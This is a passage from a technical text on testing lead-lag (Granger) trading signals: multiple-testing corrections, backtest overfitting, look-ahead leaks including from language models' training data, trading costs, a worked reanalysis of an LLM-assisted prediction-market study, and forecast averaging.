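Mood data lowered the RMSE in every row, but by only 0.3% in the linear model with the longer sample. The nonlinear models improved more, yet they remained worse than a forecast of no change, whose RMSE would have been about 286. None of the differences in directional accuracy was statistically significant.

Lachanski and Pav could not replicate the study exactly because they did not have the original mood-scoring software and about 10% of the tweets had disappeared. They cannot rule out that the software measured something theirs missed. They also point to a possible look-ahead error, since the original study used future data when it scaled each day's mood by its average over the days before and after. If mood merely reacts to the market on the same day, this scaling can create a false correlation between today's mood score and tomorrow's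 market. The original article is unclear about whether the Granger tests used the scaled series.

A hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, hired two of the original researchers as consultants and closed within a year. This is weak evidence against their forecasts, because funds close for many reasons. But Pav had estimated that a trader who sustained 86.7% accuracy would have a yearly Sharpe ratio above 8, compared with about 0.42 for the US stock market.

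*The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) tested the 30 companies in the Dow over 15 months and found more support for tweet volume than for sentiment as a predictor. The sentiment of tweets about a company Granger-caused its return for only three companies. At the 5% level, chance would produce one or two such results, and three or more about 19% of the time if the tests were independent. The number of tweets Granger-caused the size of price moves, regardless of direction, for a third of the companies, which is far more than chance would produce unless the companies' results were very strongly correlated.

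### The best of many trading rules

Trading strategies create the same problem, since anyone can try thousands on the same data and report the best. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test for this situation. Data snooping means using the same data more than once to choose a model or to judge it. The null hypothesis is that even the best strategy is no better than the benchmark. Write $\bar f_k$ for strategy k's average gain over the benchmark across n dates. The test works as follows:

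1. Calculate $\sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k$ for every strategy and record the largest value.
2. Create an artificial history by drawing random blocks of dates from the real one, using the same dates for every strategy.
3. Calculate each strategy's average gain in the artificial history, $\bar f_k^*$, and record the largest value of $\sqrt{n}\,(\bar f_k^* - \bar f_k)$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest value exceeds the real one.

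Subtracting $\bar f_k$ removes each strategy's observed advantage, so the simulation shows how good the best strategy would look through luck alone. Drawing the same dates for every strategy preserves the correlations between strategies, so fifty nearly identical ones count as little more than one. Drawing blocks of consecutive days preserves the links between neighbouring days.

In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied this test to 7,846 rules for trading the Dow. The rules used only the index's own past prices and trading volume, so they did not involve Granger causality from another series, but testing many rules carries the same risk of false findings. Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron had earlier tested 26 such rules on data from 1897 to 1986 and found that all of them beat holding cash.

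| Market and period | Yearly return of the best rule | p-value if it were the only rule | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

In the futures data, one rule earned 9.4% a year and looked significant when tested alone, but the best of 7,846 worthless rules would usually do at least as well. The best rule up to 1986 bought when the Dow was above its five-day average and sold when it was below. Over the next ten years it earned 2.8% a year, which was not significantly different from zero.

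The results for 1897–1986 survive the correction, so luck probably does not explain them. But traders may not have been able to profit from them. Over the full century to 1996, the five-day rule traded about 63 times a year and would have broken even at a cost of 0.27% per trade, which Sullivan and colleagues thought was probably below actual costs in the early decades. When they delayed trades until a day after the signal, in case some closing prices were stale, the best rule's return fell from 17.2% to 7.8% a year. Its average return was still significant, but the best Sharpe ratio was not (p = 0.26).

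The study gives three possible explanations for the failure after 1986. The later period may have been unusual, the 7,846 rules may not include every rule that was originally tried, or markets may have become more efficient as trading and computing became cheaper. The last explanation fits the evidence that trading on a signal weakens it, but the study cannot distinguish it from the other two.

A Bonferroni correction would have been useless here. With 500 artificial histories, the smallest p-value the researchers could distinguish from zero was 0.002. Multiplying that by 7,846 gives about 16, so the correction would show only that the p-value is at most 1, which is true of any p-value.

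The Reality Check can miss a good strategy when bad ones are tested alongside it. Suppose one strategy's average gain is 2.5 times its standard error, and a researcher also tests a worthless strategy whose returns are ten times as volatile. Luck alone would push the volatile strategy's average gain above the good one's about 40% of the time, so including it raises the p-value from under 1% to about 40%.

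Peter Reinhard Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability changes the Reality Check in two ways. It divides each strategy's average gain by its standard error, which brings the p-value in this example back to about 1%. It also stops very poor strategies from affecting the result. The Reality Check simulates a strategy that lost heavily as if it were as good as the benchmark, so the strategy can still win by luck. Hansen's test keeps the losses in the simulation if the average gain is far enough below zero. With ten years of daily data, the cutoff is about two standard errors below zero.

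Neither test directly suits the comparison in Granger's definition, because the two models are nested. As with the Diebold-Mariano test, the researcher needs a bootstrap designed for nested models.

### How good the best worthless strategy looks

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured yearly ratio over y years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, used this to work out how high the best of N independent, worthless strategies should be:

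$$\text{expected best Sharpe ratio} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is a constant of about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. For N = 100, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 2.53. Dividing by the square root of 5 gives an expected best ratio of 1.13 after five years.

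| Worthless strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 9,900 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 |

A researcher who built one strategy from each pair in the 100-series example should therefore expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.7 over five years, even if every signal is useless. The formula also gives the minimum backtest length that keeps the expected best ratio below 1, which is about six and a half years for 100 strategies and about fifteen years for 9,900. Correlated strategies count as fewer trials, so these figures are upper limits when the strategies are variations on a single idea.

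Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected best ratio into a test. Write SR for the measured Sharpe ratio per period, not multiplied up to a yearly figure, T for the number of periods, and SR₀ for the expected best ratio of N worthless strategies. The deflated Sharpe ratio is

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\,\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{\kappa-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right)$$

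where Φ is the normal probability, s is the skewness of the returns and κ is their kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. To set SR₀, the researcher uses the actual spread of Sharpe ratios among the trials in place of $1/\sqrt{y}$.

Suppose the best of 100 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of daily data, with normally distributed returns. If it were the only strategy tested, its true Sharpe ratio would look almost certain to be above zero. The deflated ratio is 0.79, below the usual standard of 0.95. The denominator in the deflated ratio's formula corrects for returns that are not normal. A strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally loses heavily has negative skewness, which makes its measured Sharpe ratio less reliable. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 20, the deflated ratio falls to 0.77. The change is small because daily Sharpe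 ratios are small, and it would be larger in monthly data.

The deflated ratio is stricter than a direct test of the best result. If all 100 strategies were independent and worthless, the best would reach 1.5 only about 4% of the time, so that result would count as significant in a direct test. The deflated ratio would exceed 0.95 in only one or two of every thousand such searches, because it compares the best strategy with a level that already includes luck and then also allows for that strategy's sampling error. A strategy that fails it may still have some skill.

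Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, propose reducing a reported Sharpe ratio according to how many tests the researcher ran, a reduction they call a "haircut". One method converts the ratio to a p-value, corrects the p-value for the number of tests, and converts it back to a ratio. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, the ratio of 1.5 falls to about 0.78, a haircut of nearly half.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

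Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* that holding back some data for a final test tends to be unreliable for investment backtests, although it seems to avoid the need for these corrections. A researcher can look at the result of any out-of-sample test and try again.

Their alternative splits the same data in many ways and checks whether the strategy that does best in one part of each split also tends to do well in the rest. It needs the returns of every strategy the researcher tried.

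1. Cut the history into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose half the blocks as in-sample data and use the rest as out-of-sample data. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to do this.
3. For each split, find the strategy with the best in-sample performance and its rank among all the strategies out-of-sample.
4. Count how often that strategy falls in the bottom half out-of-sample. This share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

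If every strategy is worthless, the in-sample winner is equally likely to finish in the top or bottom half out of sample, so the probability averages about 50%. If one strategy is clearly better than the others throughout the history, the probability is close to zero. For example, if the winner finished in the bottom half in 5,000 of the 12,870 splits, the probability would be 39%, and choosing by past performance would be only slightly better than choosing at random.

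The result describes the selection method and does not show whether the chosen strategy is profitable. If all the strategies lost money, the one that lost least could still finish in the top half in every split. The procedure also ignores the order of the data in time, since some splits choose the strategy on data from 2015 and test it on data from 2005. If a signal worked in every block until last year and then stopped, the probability would still be low.

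### Searching over split dates and estimation windows

A researcher with one signal and one model can still run many tests by changing where the out-of-sample period starts. Suppose a signal is useless and its forecasts are, on average, exactly as accurate as the benchmark's. If the researcher tests the last 5, 10 and 20 years separately, each at the 5% level, and reports the best result, the chance that it is significant is about 11%. It would be close to 14% if the periods did not overlap. Trying several estimation windows as well raises the chance further.

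The choice of test dates can also determine the result when the relation is real. The US term spread improved growth forecasts in 1971–84 and worsened them in 1985–99, so a researcher who ended the test in 1984 would have reported a large improvement.

In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (2012), Peter Reinhard Hansen and Allan Timmermann showed that the usual tests can reject a true null hypothesis far too often when a researcher tries several dates for splitting the data into estimation and test periods. False findings were most likely when the test period was short, and the tests detected real signals best when it was long. Hansen and Timmermann proposed a test whose critical values account for the search over dates.

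Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue correct for searching across estimation windows in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (2012). Their method calculates the test statistic for every window length in a range, then compares the largest or the average with critical values derived for that purpose. It also helps researchers who tried only one window, because a single arbitrary choice may miss a signal that other windows would detect.

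Results for all reasonable windows and dates are useful even without a formal test. A signal that beats the benchmark with windows from five to twenty years is more credible than one that does so only with an eight-year window.

### Trials that nobody recorded

Like Inoue and Kilian's critical values, all these corrections need a complete list of what the researcher tried. In the earlier example, the deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.79 for 100 trials. If the researcher had run 1,000 similar trials, it would be 0.54. If the researcher had recorded only 10 of those 1,000, the reported value would be 0.96, and the strategy would pass.

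False findings can arise without dishonesty. Sullivan and colleagues describe how investors try thousands of rules over many decades, remember the ones that did well and forget the rest. A researcher who then tests 26 well-known rules runs only 26 tests, but those rules became well known partly because they had worked on the same data. In the Twitter study, the 49 tests do not include any earlier versions of the mood-scoring software, and Lachanski and Pav suggest that choices made while developing it may have fitted noise in the data.

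White compares the problem to a newsletter scam. Each week, the sender tells half the recipients that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If the scam starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will receive ten correct predictions in a row. A statistical test of the letters sent to those ten people would find remarkable skill because it would leave out the letters sent to everyone else.

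Corrections for multiple testing also fail to detect an error that every trial shares. If all 7,846 trading rules assume a price at which nobody could have traded, the best rule can pass the Reality Check because its result is not due to luck, even though nobody could have earned the profits.

A researcher can log every trial, including abandoned ones, and save the returns of each so that others can repeat the corrections for multiple testing. The best check on earlier searches by other people is still data from after the search ended, with the whole method fixed beforehand. If the researcher changes the strategy because of the result, the new data become part of the search too.

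## Building a backtest that uses no future information

The usual way to guard against look-ahead is a walk-forward backtest, which moves through history in order and repeats the whole forecasting procedure at each step, using only data that existed at that point.

### Walking forward through the data

Suppose a researcher has daily returns for 20 stock indices and wants to trade on Granger relations between them. There are 380 directed pairs. A walk-forward backtest could go like this:

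1. Take the 500 trading days up to the close of day t and ignore everything later.
2. Using only those days, scale the series, test every pair at several lag lengths, choose the pairs and lags, and estimate the coefficients.
3. After the close of day t, put the latest returns into the fitted equations to get forecasts.
4. Trade on day t+1 at a price that was available after the forecast, and subtract the costs.
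5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20 days with the same equations.
6. Move the 500-day window forward by 20 days, discard the old choices and return to step 2.

Researchers often skip part of step 2 by choosing the pairs once, from the whole history, and re-estimating only the coefficients. With 100 unrelated series and 1,000 days, the best of the 9,900 directed pairs would show a correlation of about 0.12 between the leader's return and the follower's return the next day. That looks stronger than the real signal in the earlier examples, which had a coefficient of 0.1. Re-estimating the coefficient every month would not fix this, because the researcher chose the pair for its good results on the test days.

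The same applies to the holding period, the trading threshold and the window length. To choose them fairly, the researcher can split the past data again, fit each version on the earlier part, compare the versions on the later part, and use the best-performing version in the next test block. Souza (2026) does this with cryptocurrency prices in *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity*. Because the best version's result in the comparison is partly luck, Souza uses the comparison only to screen versions and counts only the returns from the blocks that follow.

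The price in step 4 should let the trader earn the forecast return. The regression in a Granger test with one daily lag forecasts the return from the close of day t to the close of day t+1, so a trader who buys at the close of day t+1 misses all of it. A trader who buys at the open of day t+1 can still earn the return during that session, but then the regression should forecast that return. In Tokyo, overnight and daytime returns were related to the US return with opposite signs.

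### How the future leaks in

Governments revise GDP and many other statistics for years, so today's figure for 2015 contains information that nobody had in 2015. A researcher can avoid this problem by using an archive of the figures as they stood on each date, and by treating each figure as available only from its release date instead of from the quarter it describes. Where no archive exists, the researcher can only disclose the problem, as Lee does for stock-return data downloaded in September 2026.

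Seasonal adjustment is a less obvious source of future information. Agencies usually remove seasonal patterns with a filter that averages values on both sides of each date. Suppose a filter replaces each value of X with the average of the previous, current and next values, and that X and Y have a same-day correlation of 0.5 but neither leads the other. Yesterday's filtered X then contains a third of today's X, and its correlation with today's Y is 0.29. A Granger test would wrongly find that X leads Y. Using unadjusted data avoids this, as does rerunning the filter at each simulated date using only the data available then.

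Ashley and colleagues had this problem in their study of advertising. They could get unadjusted figures for consumption but not for advertising, and they expected the mismatch to favour finding that advertising drives consumption. They still found no good evidence that it does.

Scaling a series by its full-sample average and standard deviation leaks future information in a similar way, because a crisis in 2020 then changes which values count as high in 2015. Souza instead compares each indicator with its median and typical deviation over the preceding 5,000 minutes. Regime models carry the same risk, since a "smoothed" probability that the market was turbulent on some date uses data from after that date. A "filtered" probability uses only data up to that date, but as Lee points out, it still leaks if the researcher estimated the model on the full period.

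When the target covers several days, the outcomes of the most recent signals extend past the forecast date. If the target is the return over the next five days, the latest signal with a known outcome at the close of day 100 is the one from day 95. Training on the signal from day 96 at that point would use the return of day 101.

A backtest can also use future information through its list of assets. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) tested a strategy on the current members of an index of small Indian companies. This left out 1,185 companies, 82.5% of all that had belonged to the index during the study period, and overstated performance by 23.3%. A backtest should use the index members on each simulated date and include the final losses of firms and contracts that disappeared. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trading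 system FinCon admitted only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined, a count no trader could have known at the start.

To measure the effect of such leaks, a researcher can break one rule at a time and keep everything else fixed. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) compares a clean backtest with five versions built this way. In *QuantCortex*, Chan and Lee (2026) ran a similar test on monthly strategies for nine US sector funds from 2018 to 2025, changing only the accounting and keeping the portfolio decisions the same. The table gives the yearly Sharpe ratio of each strategy.

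| Strategy | Correct timing, with costs | Also credited with the return just before the trade | Correct timing, no trading costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy funds that rose over the past year | 0.494 | 0.526 | 0.525 |
| Buy the three strongest funds of the past year, ignoring the last month | 0.596 | 0.572 | 0.630 |
| Buy the three that fell most in five days | 0.439 | 0.055 | 0.531 |
| Machine-learning forecast | 0.529 | 0.409 | 0.606 |

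The timing error made most of the strategies look worse. The third strategy buys funds that have just fallen, so counting the return from before the trade includes part of that fall in its results. A disappointing backtest can therefore contain look-ahead too, and researchers who check the timing only when results look too good will miss some errors.

### Purged cross-validation

Walk-forward testing never tests on the first training window, and its result depends on a single sequence of events. Cross-validation gets more tests from the same history by dividing it into blocks and testing on each block in turn after training on all the others. Marcos López de Prado adapted this method to financial data in his 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*.

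A researcher might split 1,000 days into five blocks of 200 and, for each day, forecast the return over the next five days. To test the model on days 401–600, the researcher starts with the other 800 days and drops days 397–400 and 601–604, because their five-day returns overlap with those of the test days. This is called purging. The researcher also drops a short stretch after that, perhaps days 605–614, because signals on those days may use lagged values from the test period. López de Prado calls this an embargo. The model trains on the remaining 782 days.

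Purging removes the overlap, but the model that forecasts day 401 still trains on data from days 615–1,000. Suppose X had no relation to Y until day 400 and a coefficient of 0.3 afterwards. The cross-validated model would train on about equal numbers of days with and without the relation, estimate a coefficient near 0.15, and achieve three-quarters of the possible gain on days 401–600. A forecaster at the close of day 400 would have seen no relation and started with no gain.

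Purged cross-validation is therefore a reasonable way to choose lags or other settings inside a training window, where all the data are already in the past. It can't show how a forecaster would have coped with a changing relation, which is the main worry with Granger signals.

### Fees, spreads and price impact

Traders pay fees to brokers and exchanges. They also pay the spread, the gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers accept. Price impact is the cost of moving the market with one's own order. A common rule of thumb is that impact per share grows with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large costs twice as much per share in impact.

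Suppose X is one market's return, Y is another market's return in the next session, and both have a standard deviation of 1%. If the coefficient of Y on X is 0.1 and the sample covers 1,000 days, the t-statistic is about 3.2. A trader who knows the coefficient takes a position at the start of each session and closes it at the end. Each trade costs 0.01% in fees, 0.02% for half the spread and 0.02% in impact, so the round trip costs 0.10%.

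| Rule | Average gain per day before costs | Average cost per day | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade every day | 0.080% | 0.100% | −5.1% |
| Trade only when the forecast move exceeds 0.10% | 0.048% | 0.032% | +4.2% |

The first rule has a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 before costs, three times that of the US stock market, but it loses money after costs. The second trades on about a third of days and makes a profit, but its Sharpe ratio is below 0.5. Doubling the impact would nearly eliminate that profit unless the trader raised the threshold.

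Published backtests often leave these costs out. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) estimates that round-trip costs of 0.10–0.20% can reduce the annual return of a system that trades daily by 25 to 50 percentage points. It also cites a retest of one such system, FinMem, whose reported gain of 23.26% on Microsoft shares became a loss of 22.04%. The retest added costs but also used a slightly different period, so costs may explain only part of the change. Xu and colleagues cite another retest in which costs cut a Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. With one year of data, neither ratio is reliably different from zero.

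Chan and Lee charged 0.13% of the value of every purchase and sale. Removing the charge raised returns by 0.57 to 1.81 percentage points a year, even though the strategies chose new portfolios only once a month. It also changed which strategies ranked highest. *AutoQuant* (2025) shows that a backtest of cryptocurrency futures that includes fees can still overstate returns if it omits slippage (the gap between the expected and actual price) and the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other.

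### A Granger strategy on prediction markets

*LLM as a Risk Manager* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a walk-forward test of Granger signals on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens. A contract's price in cents is roughly the market's estimate of the event's probability in percent. The test covered 554 markets on economic events, such as whether US growth would exceed 2%, between October 2021 and November 2025.

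The backtest had 18 rounds, each with 60 days of training and 30 days of testing. In each training window, the researchers ran Granger tests on all pairs of markets in both directions with one to five lags, and kept the 100 pairs with the strongest evidence. They then chose 20 of these pairs in two ways. One portfolio contained the 20 pairs with the lowest p-values. For the other, they asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI language model, to read the events' descriptions and rate whether a plausible economic mechanism linked them, then re-ranked the pairs using these ratings. During the test, a move in the leader's price triggered a trade in the follower the next day, and the simulated trader held the position for seven days.

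They did not report the number of trades, but the other figures imply it. If w is the share of winning trades, G the average gain and L the average loss, then

$$\text{number of trades} = \frac{\text{total profit}}{w\,G - (1-w)\,L}$$

For the first portfolio, the denominator is 0.514 × 724 − 0.486 × 649, or about $57 per trade. Dividing $4,100 by $57 gives 72 trades. The last two columns cover only trades after 31 May 2024, the date OpenAI gives for the end of the language model's training data.

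| | Lowest p-values | Re-ranked by language model | Lowest p-values, after May 2024 | Re-ranked, after May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning trades | 51.4% | 54.5% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Average gain | $724 | $636 | $614 | $656 |
| Average loss | $649 | $347 | $700 | $418 |
| Total profit | $4,100 | $12,500 | $3,800 | $7,200 |
| Implied number of trades | 72 | 66 | 34 | 29 |
| Implied winning trades | 37 | 36 | 21 | 18 |
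| Implied profit per trade | $57 | $189 | $112 | $248 |

The implied counts reproduce the reported percentages exactly, which suggests the counts are right. The language model's portfolio had one fewer winning trade and five fewer losing trades than the other portfolio. Tossing a coin would win at least 36 of 66 trades about 27% of the time.

The total profit is stronger evidence than the win rate. If every win and every loss had been of average size, the $12,500 would be 3.1 standard errors above zero. Real gains and losses vary, so this is the most favourable case. If the standard deviations of gains and losses equalled their averages, the figure would be about 2.1. If trades also succeeded or failed in groups of four, it would be about 1.1. Such grouping is likely because many contracts concern the same economic news. The $4,100 is only 0.7 standard errors above zero even in the most favourable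 case.

Kim and colleagues emphasise the smaller losses, which appeared at all seven holding periods they tried, from 1 to 21 days. Their main results use the seven-day period, which showed the smallest improvement in win rate, so they do not seem to have chosen it to make the win rate look better. But all seven versions trade on largely the same signals, so their agreement adds little evidence.

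The protocol mentions no fees, spreads or price impact, and the profits are small relative to these costs. Kim and colleagues give a position size of 100, but 100 contracts that pay $1 each can't gain $724. The amounts fit a position of 10,000 contracts, which would gain $100 for each cent of price change. On that reading, the first portfolio earned about 0.6 cents per contract and the second about 1.9 cents. A one-cent spread would have turned the first portfolio's profit into a loss, and a two-cent spread would have done the same to the second's. With only 100 contracts, the second portfolio's total profit would have been $125.

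Spreads may well have been wider, because many of these contracts probably changed price rarely. Any move in a leader's price triggered a trade, yet 20 pairs over 18 rounds produced only about 70 trades out of 360 opportunities, although some contracts may have expired. Rare trading would also make stale prices, and therefore false leads, more likely.

The researchers were right to choose new pairs in each training window and to trade a day later. However, they dropped contracts with little activity without saying which data they used to judge activity. Unless they used only the training window, this is look-ahead. They also set each trade's direction by the same-day correlation between the two prices, which is doubtful because a lagged effect can have the opposite sign. The language model assigned its own sign to each pair, so its portfolio may have benefited from better directions as well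 as better pairs. The results justify a larger test with real quotes, but they do not show that anyone could have made money.

### Look-ahead in a language model's training data

A researcher can restrict a backtest's prices and news to what was available by each simulated date, but a language model's training text may include later events. One pair in the Kalshi study linked China's 2022 growth to world growth in 2022, and GPT-5-nano's training data included text from after both results. A researcher can't find this leak by checking the input data, because the information is in the model's parameters.

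Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured lookahead bias by giving Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, ticker symbol and a date, and asking whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Kodak's shares rose by about 318% during trading on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan. Given only the name, ticker and date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up".

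The average probability of an answer other than "unknown" was well above zero for years up to the end of the model's training data in December 2023, and almost zero afterwards. The researchers then used the model to forecast next-day returns from headlines. When this probability was one standard deviation higher, the forecast's link to returns was about 32% stronger. This effect disappeared in 2024, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because the probability barely varied that year, which made any effect hard to measure.

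*DatedGPT* (2026) offers a more direct fix, a series of small models, each trained only on text up to the end of a given year from 2013 to 2024. A setup that allowed look-ahead showed a statistically significant gain over these models from the future information. The drawback is that the researcher must use a small model built for the purpose instead of the best one available.

Most researchers instead test only on dates after the model's training data end. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked how reliable the published cutoff dates are. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026, and looked for the month when each model's accuracy finished dropping to a lower level.

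| Model | End of knowledge, according to the developer | Measured end of financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

For the two GPT models, a backtest that started the day after the published cutoff would have included months partly covered by their training data. The measured cutoffs are also uncertain. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the likely range is July 2024 to April 2025.

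Li and colleagues also asked four models to rank 30 US stocks and funds by expected return over the next month, and compared each with an older model on the same months. Relative to the older model, the correlation between rankings and actual returns was 0.33 lower after the models' knowledge cutoff than before it. In China the drop was only 0.05 and not significant. The periods were only three to six months long, so the estimate of the US drop is imprecise. The effect also depends on the task. The models' ability to state past company earnings fell sharply in some cases, but the error of their earnings forecasts did not change significantly relative to the older model's. *HindsightBench* (2026) therefore measures a model's knowledge cutoff on the same task that the researcher wants to backtest.

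The Kalshi results give little sign that the language model's portfolio depended on such knowledge. If the later trades are a subset of all the trades, its profit per trade exceeded the other portfolio's by about $135 before June 2024 and $137 afterwards. But each portfolio had only about 30 trades in each period, so these figures could easily hide a large difference between the periods.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) argues that the main weakness of testing after the training data end is that test periods are short. A strategy with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of 1 after one year and 2 after four years. By then, the researcher will probably want to use a newer model, whose training data cover the test period. Xu and colleagues examined ten studies with real market prices and full dates, and eight had no continuous test as long as a year. None of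 the 18 studies in their review fully documented the timing of information, exposure to training data, choice of assets or trading costs.

### Tests fixed in advance and live trials

Before seeing the test data, a researcher can fix the whole procedure, including the markets, window lengths, costs and measure of success. Chan and Lee wrote their protocol before they requested prices for the sector funds. Lee stored one in a time-stamped repository and kept 2025 to August 2026 out of earlier forecast tests. Both acknowledge the limits of this approach. The market's history was already public, and a researcher who remembers which sectors did well can unintentionally write that knowledge into a protocol.

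The researcher should also publish the date and price of every simulated trade so that others can recompute the returns. This matters more now that AI agents write backtests. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents in 120 sessions, in which a language model played an investor and the agent built a backtest of the investor's strategy. The agent delivered the right strategy in 25 sessions. It also kept to the permitted dates in 15 of those, and avoided look-ahead as well in 14. None of these sessions produced trades that reproduced the reported returns, although the simulated investor was sometimes satisfied.

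In a live trial, the future data do not exist yet, so they cannot leak. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compares backtests with live results for 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions had sold to large investors. With returns scaled to the same volatility, the average was 4.1% a year before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after. The decline was worst for strategies launched after an unusually good run for their type, which suggests that institutions launch strategies when recent history makes them look good. Liu works for an asset manager that supplied the data. All the returns are before trading costs, so investors probably earned less.

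A trial with simulated money can check the timing and the quoted prices, but only real orders can show price impact and whether anyone will take the other side. The trial also needs a length and a stopping rule set in advance, or the researcher can stop after a lucky month. A weak signal may need a very long trial. For example, if the language model's Kalshi portfolio paid a one-cent spread, its profit would fall from $189 to $89 per trade. Assuming that the standard deviation of gains equals the average gain, and likewise for losses, the expected t-statistic would reach 2 only after about 260 trades, or almost six years at the backtest's pace.

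## Methods meant to keep the forecasts accurate

Forecasters who distrust a signal can give old data less weight, average many forecasts, let coefficients vary with the regime, use the signal only while it seems to work, or look for predictors whose effect should not change. Each method has a drawback, usually more estimation error, that can outweigh its benefit.

### Discounting old data

A long estimation window gives precise coefficients that may be out of date, while a short one gives current but noisy ones. In the earlier model, where X and the noise have a variance of 1, estimating the coefficient on R days adds 1/R to the MSFE. Suppose the coefficient also takes a small random step each day, with variance q. The average coefficient in the window then differs from today's by an amount with a variance of about qR/3, so the total cost is

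$$\frac{1}{R} + \frac{qR}{3}$$

The forecast error from estimating the coefficient is lowest when the estimation window is $R = \sqrt{3/q}$ days, where $q$ is the variance of the coefficient's daily change. If the coefficient typically drifts by 0.1 over 250 days, $q$ is 0.00004 and the best window is 274 days. When the coefficient is near 0.1, the signal would reduce the mean squared forecast error by about 0.01 if the coefficient were known exactly.

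| Data used | Cost of noise | Cost of staleness | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 60 days | 0.0167 | 0.0008 | −0.0075 |
| Latest 274 days | 0.0037 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 |
| Latest 1,000 days | 0.0010 | 0.0133 | −0.0043 |
| All days, with weights that halve every 110 days | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0037 |

Even the best window keeps only about a quarter of the signal's value. Gradually declining weights do better because a window gives a day from nine months ago the same weight as yesterday. Rossi cites a 2013 proof by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich that exponentially declining weights are optimal for small, continuous changes, under some simplifying assumptions.

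Keeping some data from before a sudden change can still improve forecasts. Suppose the coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.2 fifty days ago. Using only those 50 days gives a gain of 0.020 over the benchmark. Adding the 50 days before the change biases the estimate towards 0.25 but halves its variance, and the gain rises to 0.0275. Pesaran and Timmermann made this general point in 2007.

If the average of Y has shifted, a forecaster can add the latest forecast error to the next forecast. This is called an intercept correction. With a noise variance of 1 and a shift of size d, the uncorrected forecast has an MSFE of 1 + d². The correction removes the shift but adds the noise from the latest error, so the corrected forecast has an MSFE of 2. The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise.

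Forecasters don't know how fast the coefficient is drifting, so they can choose the window that did best on recent data or average the forecasts from many window lengths. Rossi says averaging has worked well. Stock and Watson found that short windows and drifting coefficients often raised the MSFE of small models fitted to postwar US data, because the extra noise outweighed the reduction in bias.

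### Averaging many weak forecasts

Suppose ten unrelated signals each predict Y with a coefficient of 0.1, and the forecaster has 60 observations. The forecaster could use one signal, put all ten in one regression, or fit ten separate regressions and average their forecasts.

| Forecast | Relative MSFE |
|---|---|
| One signal | 1.01 |
| Ten signals in one regression | 1.09 |
| Average of ten one-signal forecasts | 0.98 |

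Averaging the forecasts from the ten signals improves accuracy, even though each signal alone makes the forecast worse. The estimation errors partly cancel, and each forecast has a weight of only one tenth, so a single bad coefficient has little effect. If three of the ten signals stopped working, the relative MSFE would still be 0.99. If all ten stopped, it would be about 1.003. If all ten coefficients reversed sign, it would be about 1.02, because errors that the forecasts share do not cancel.

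A forecaster with one signal can reduce the damage by shrinking the forecast, which means multiplying it by a number s between 0 and 1. The best choice is

$$s = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + 1/R}$$

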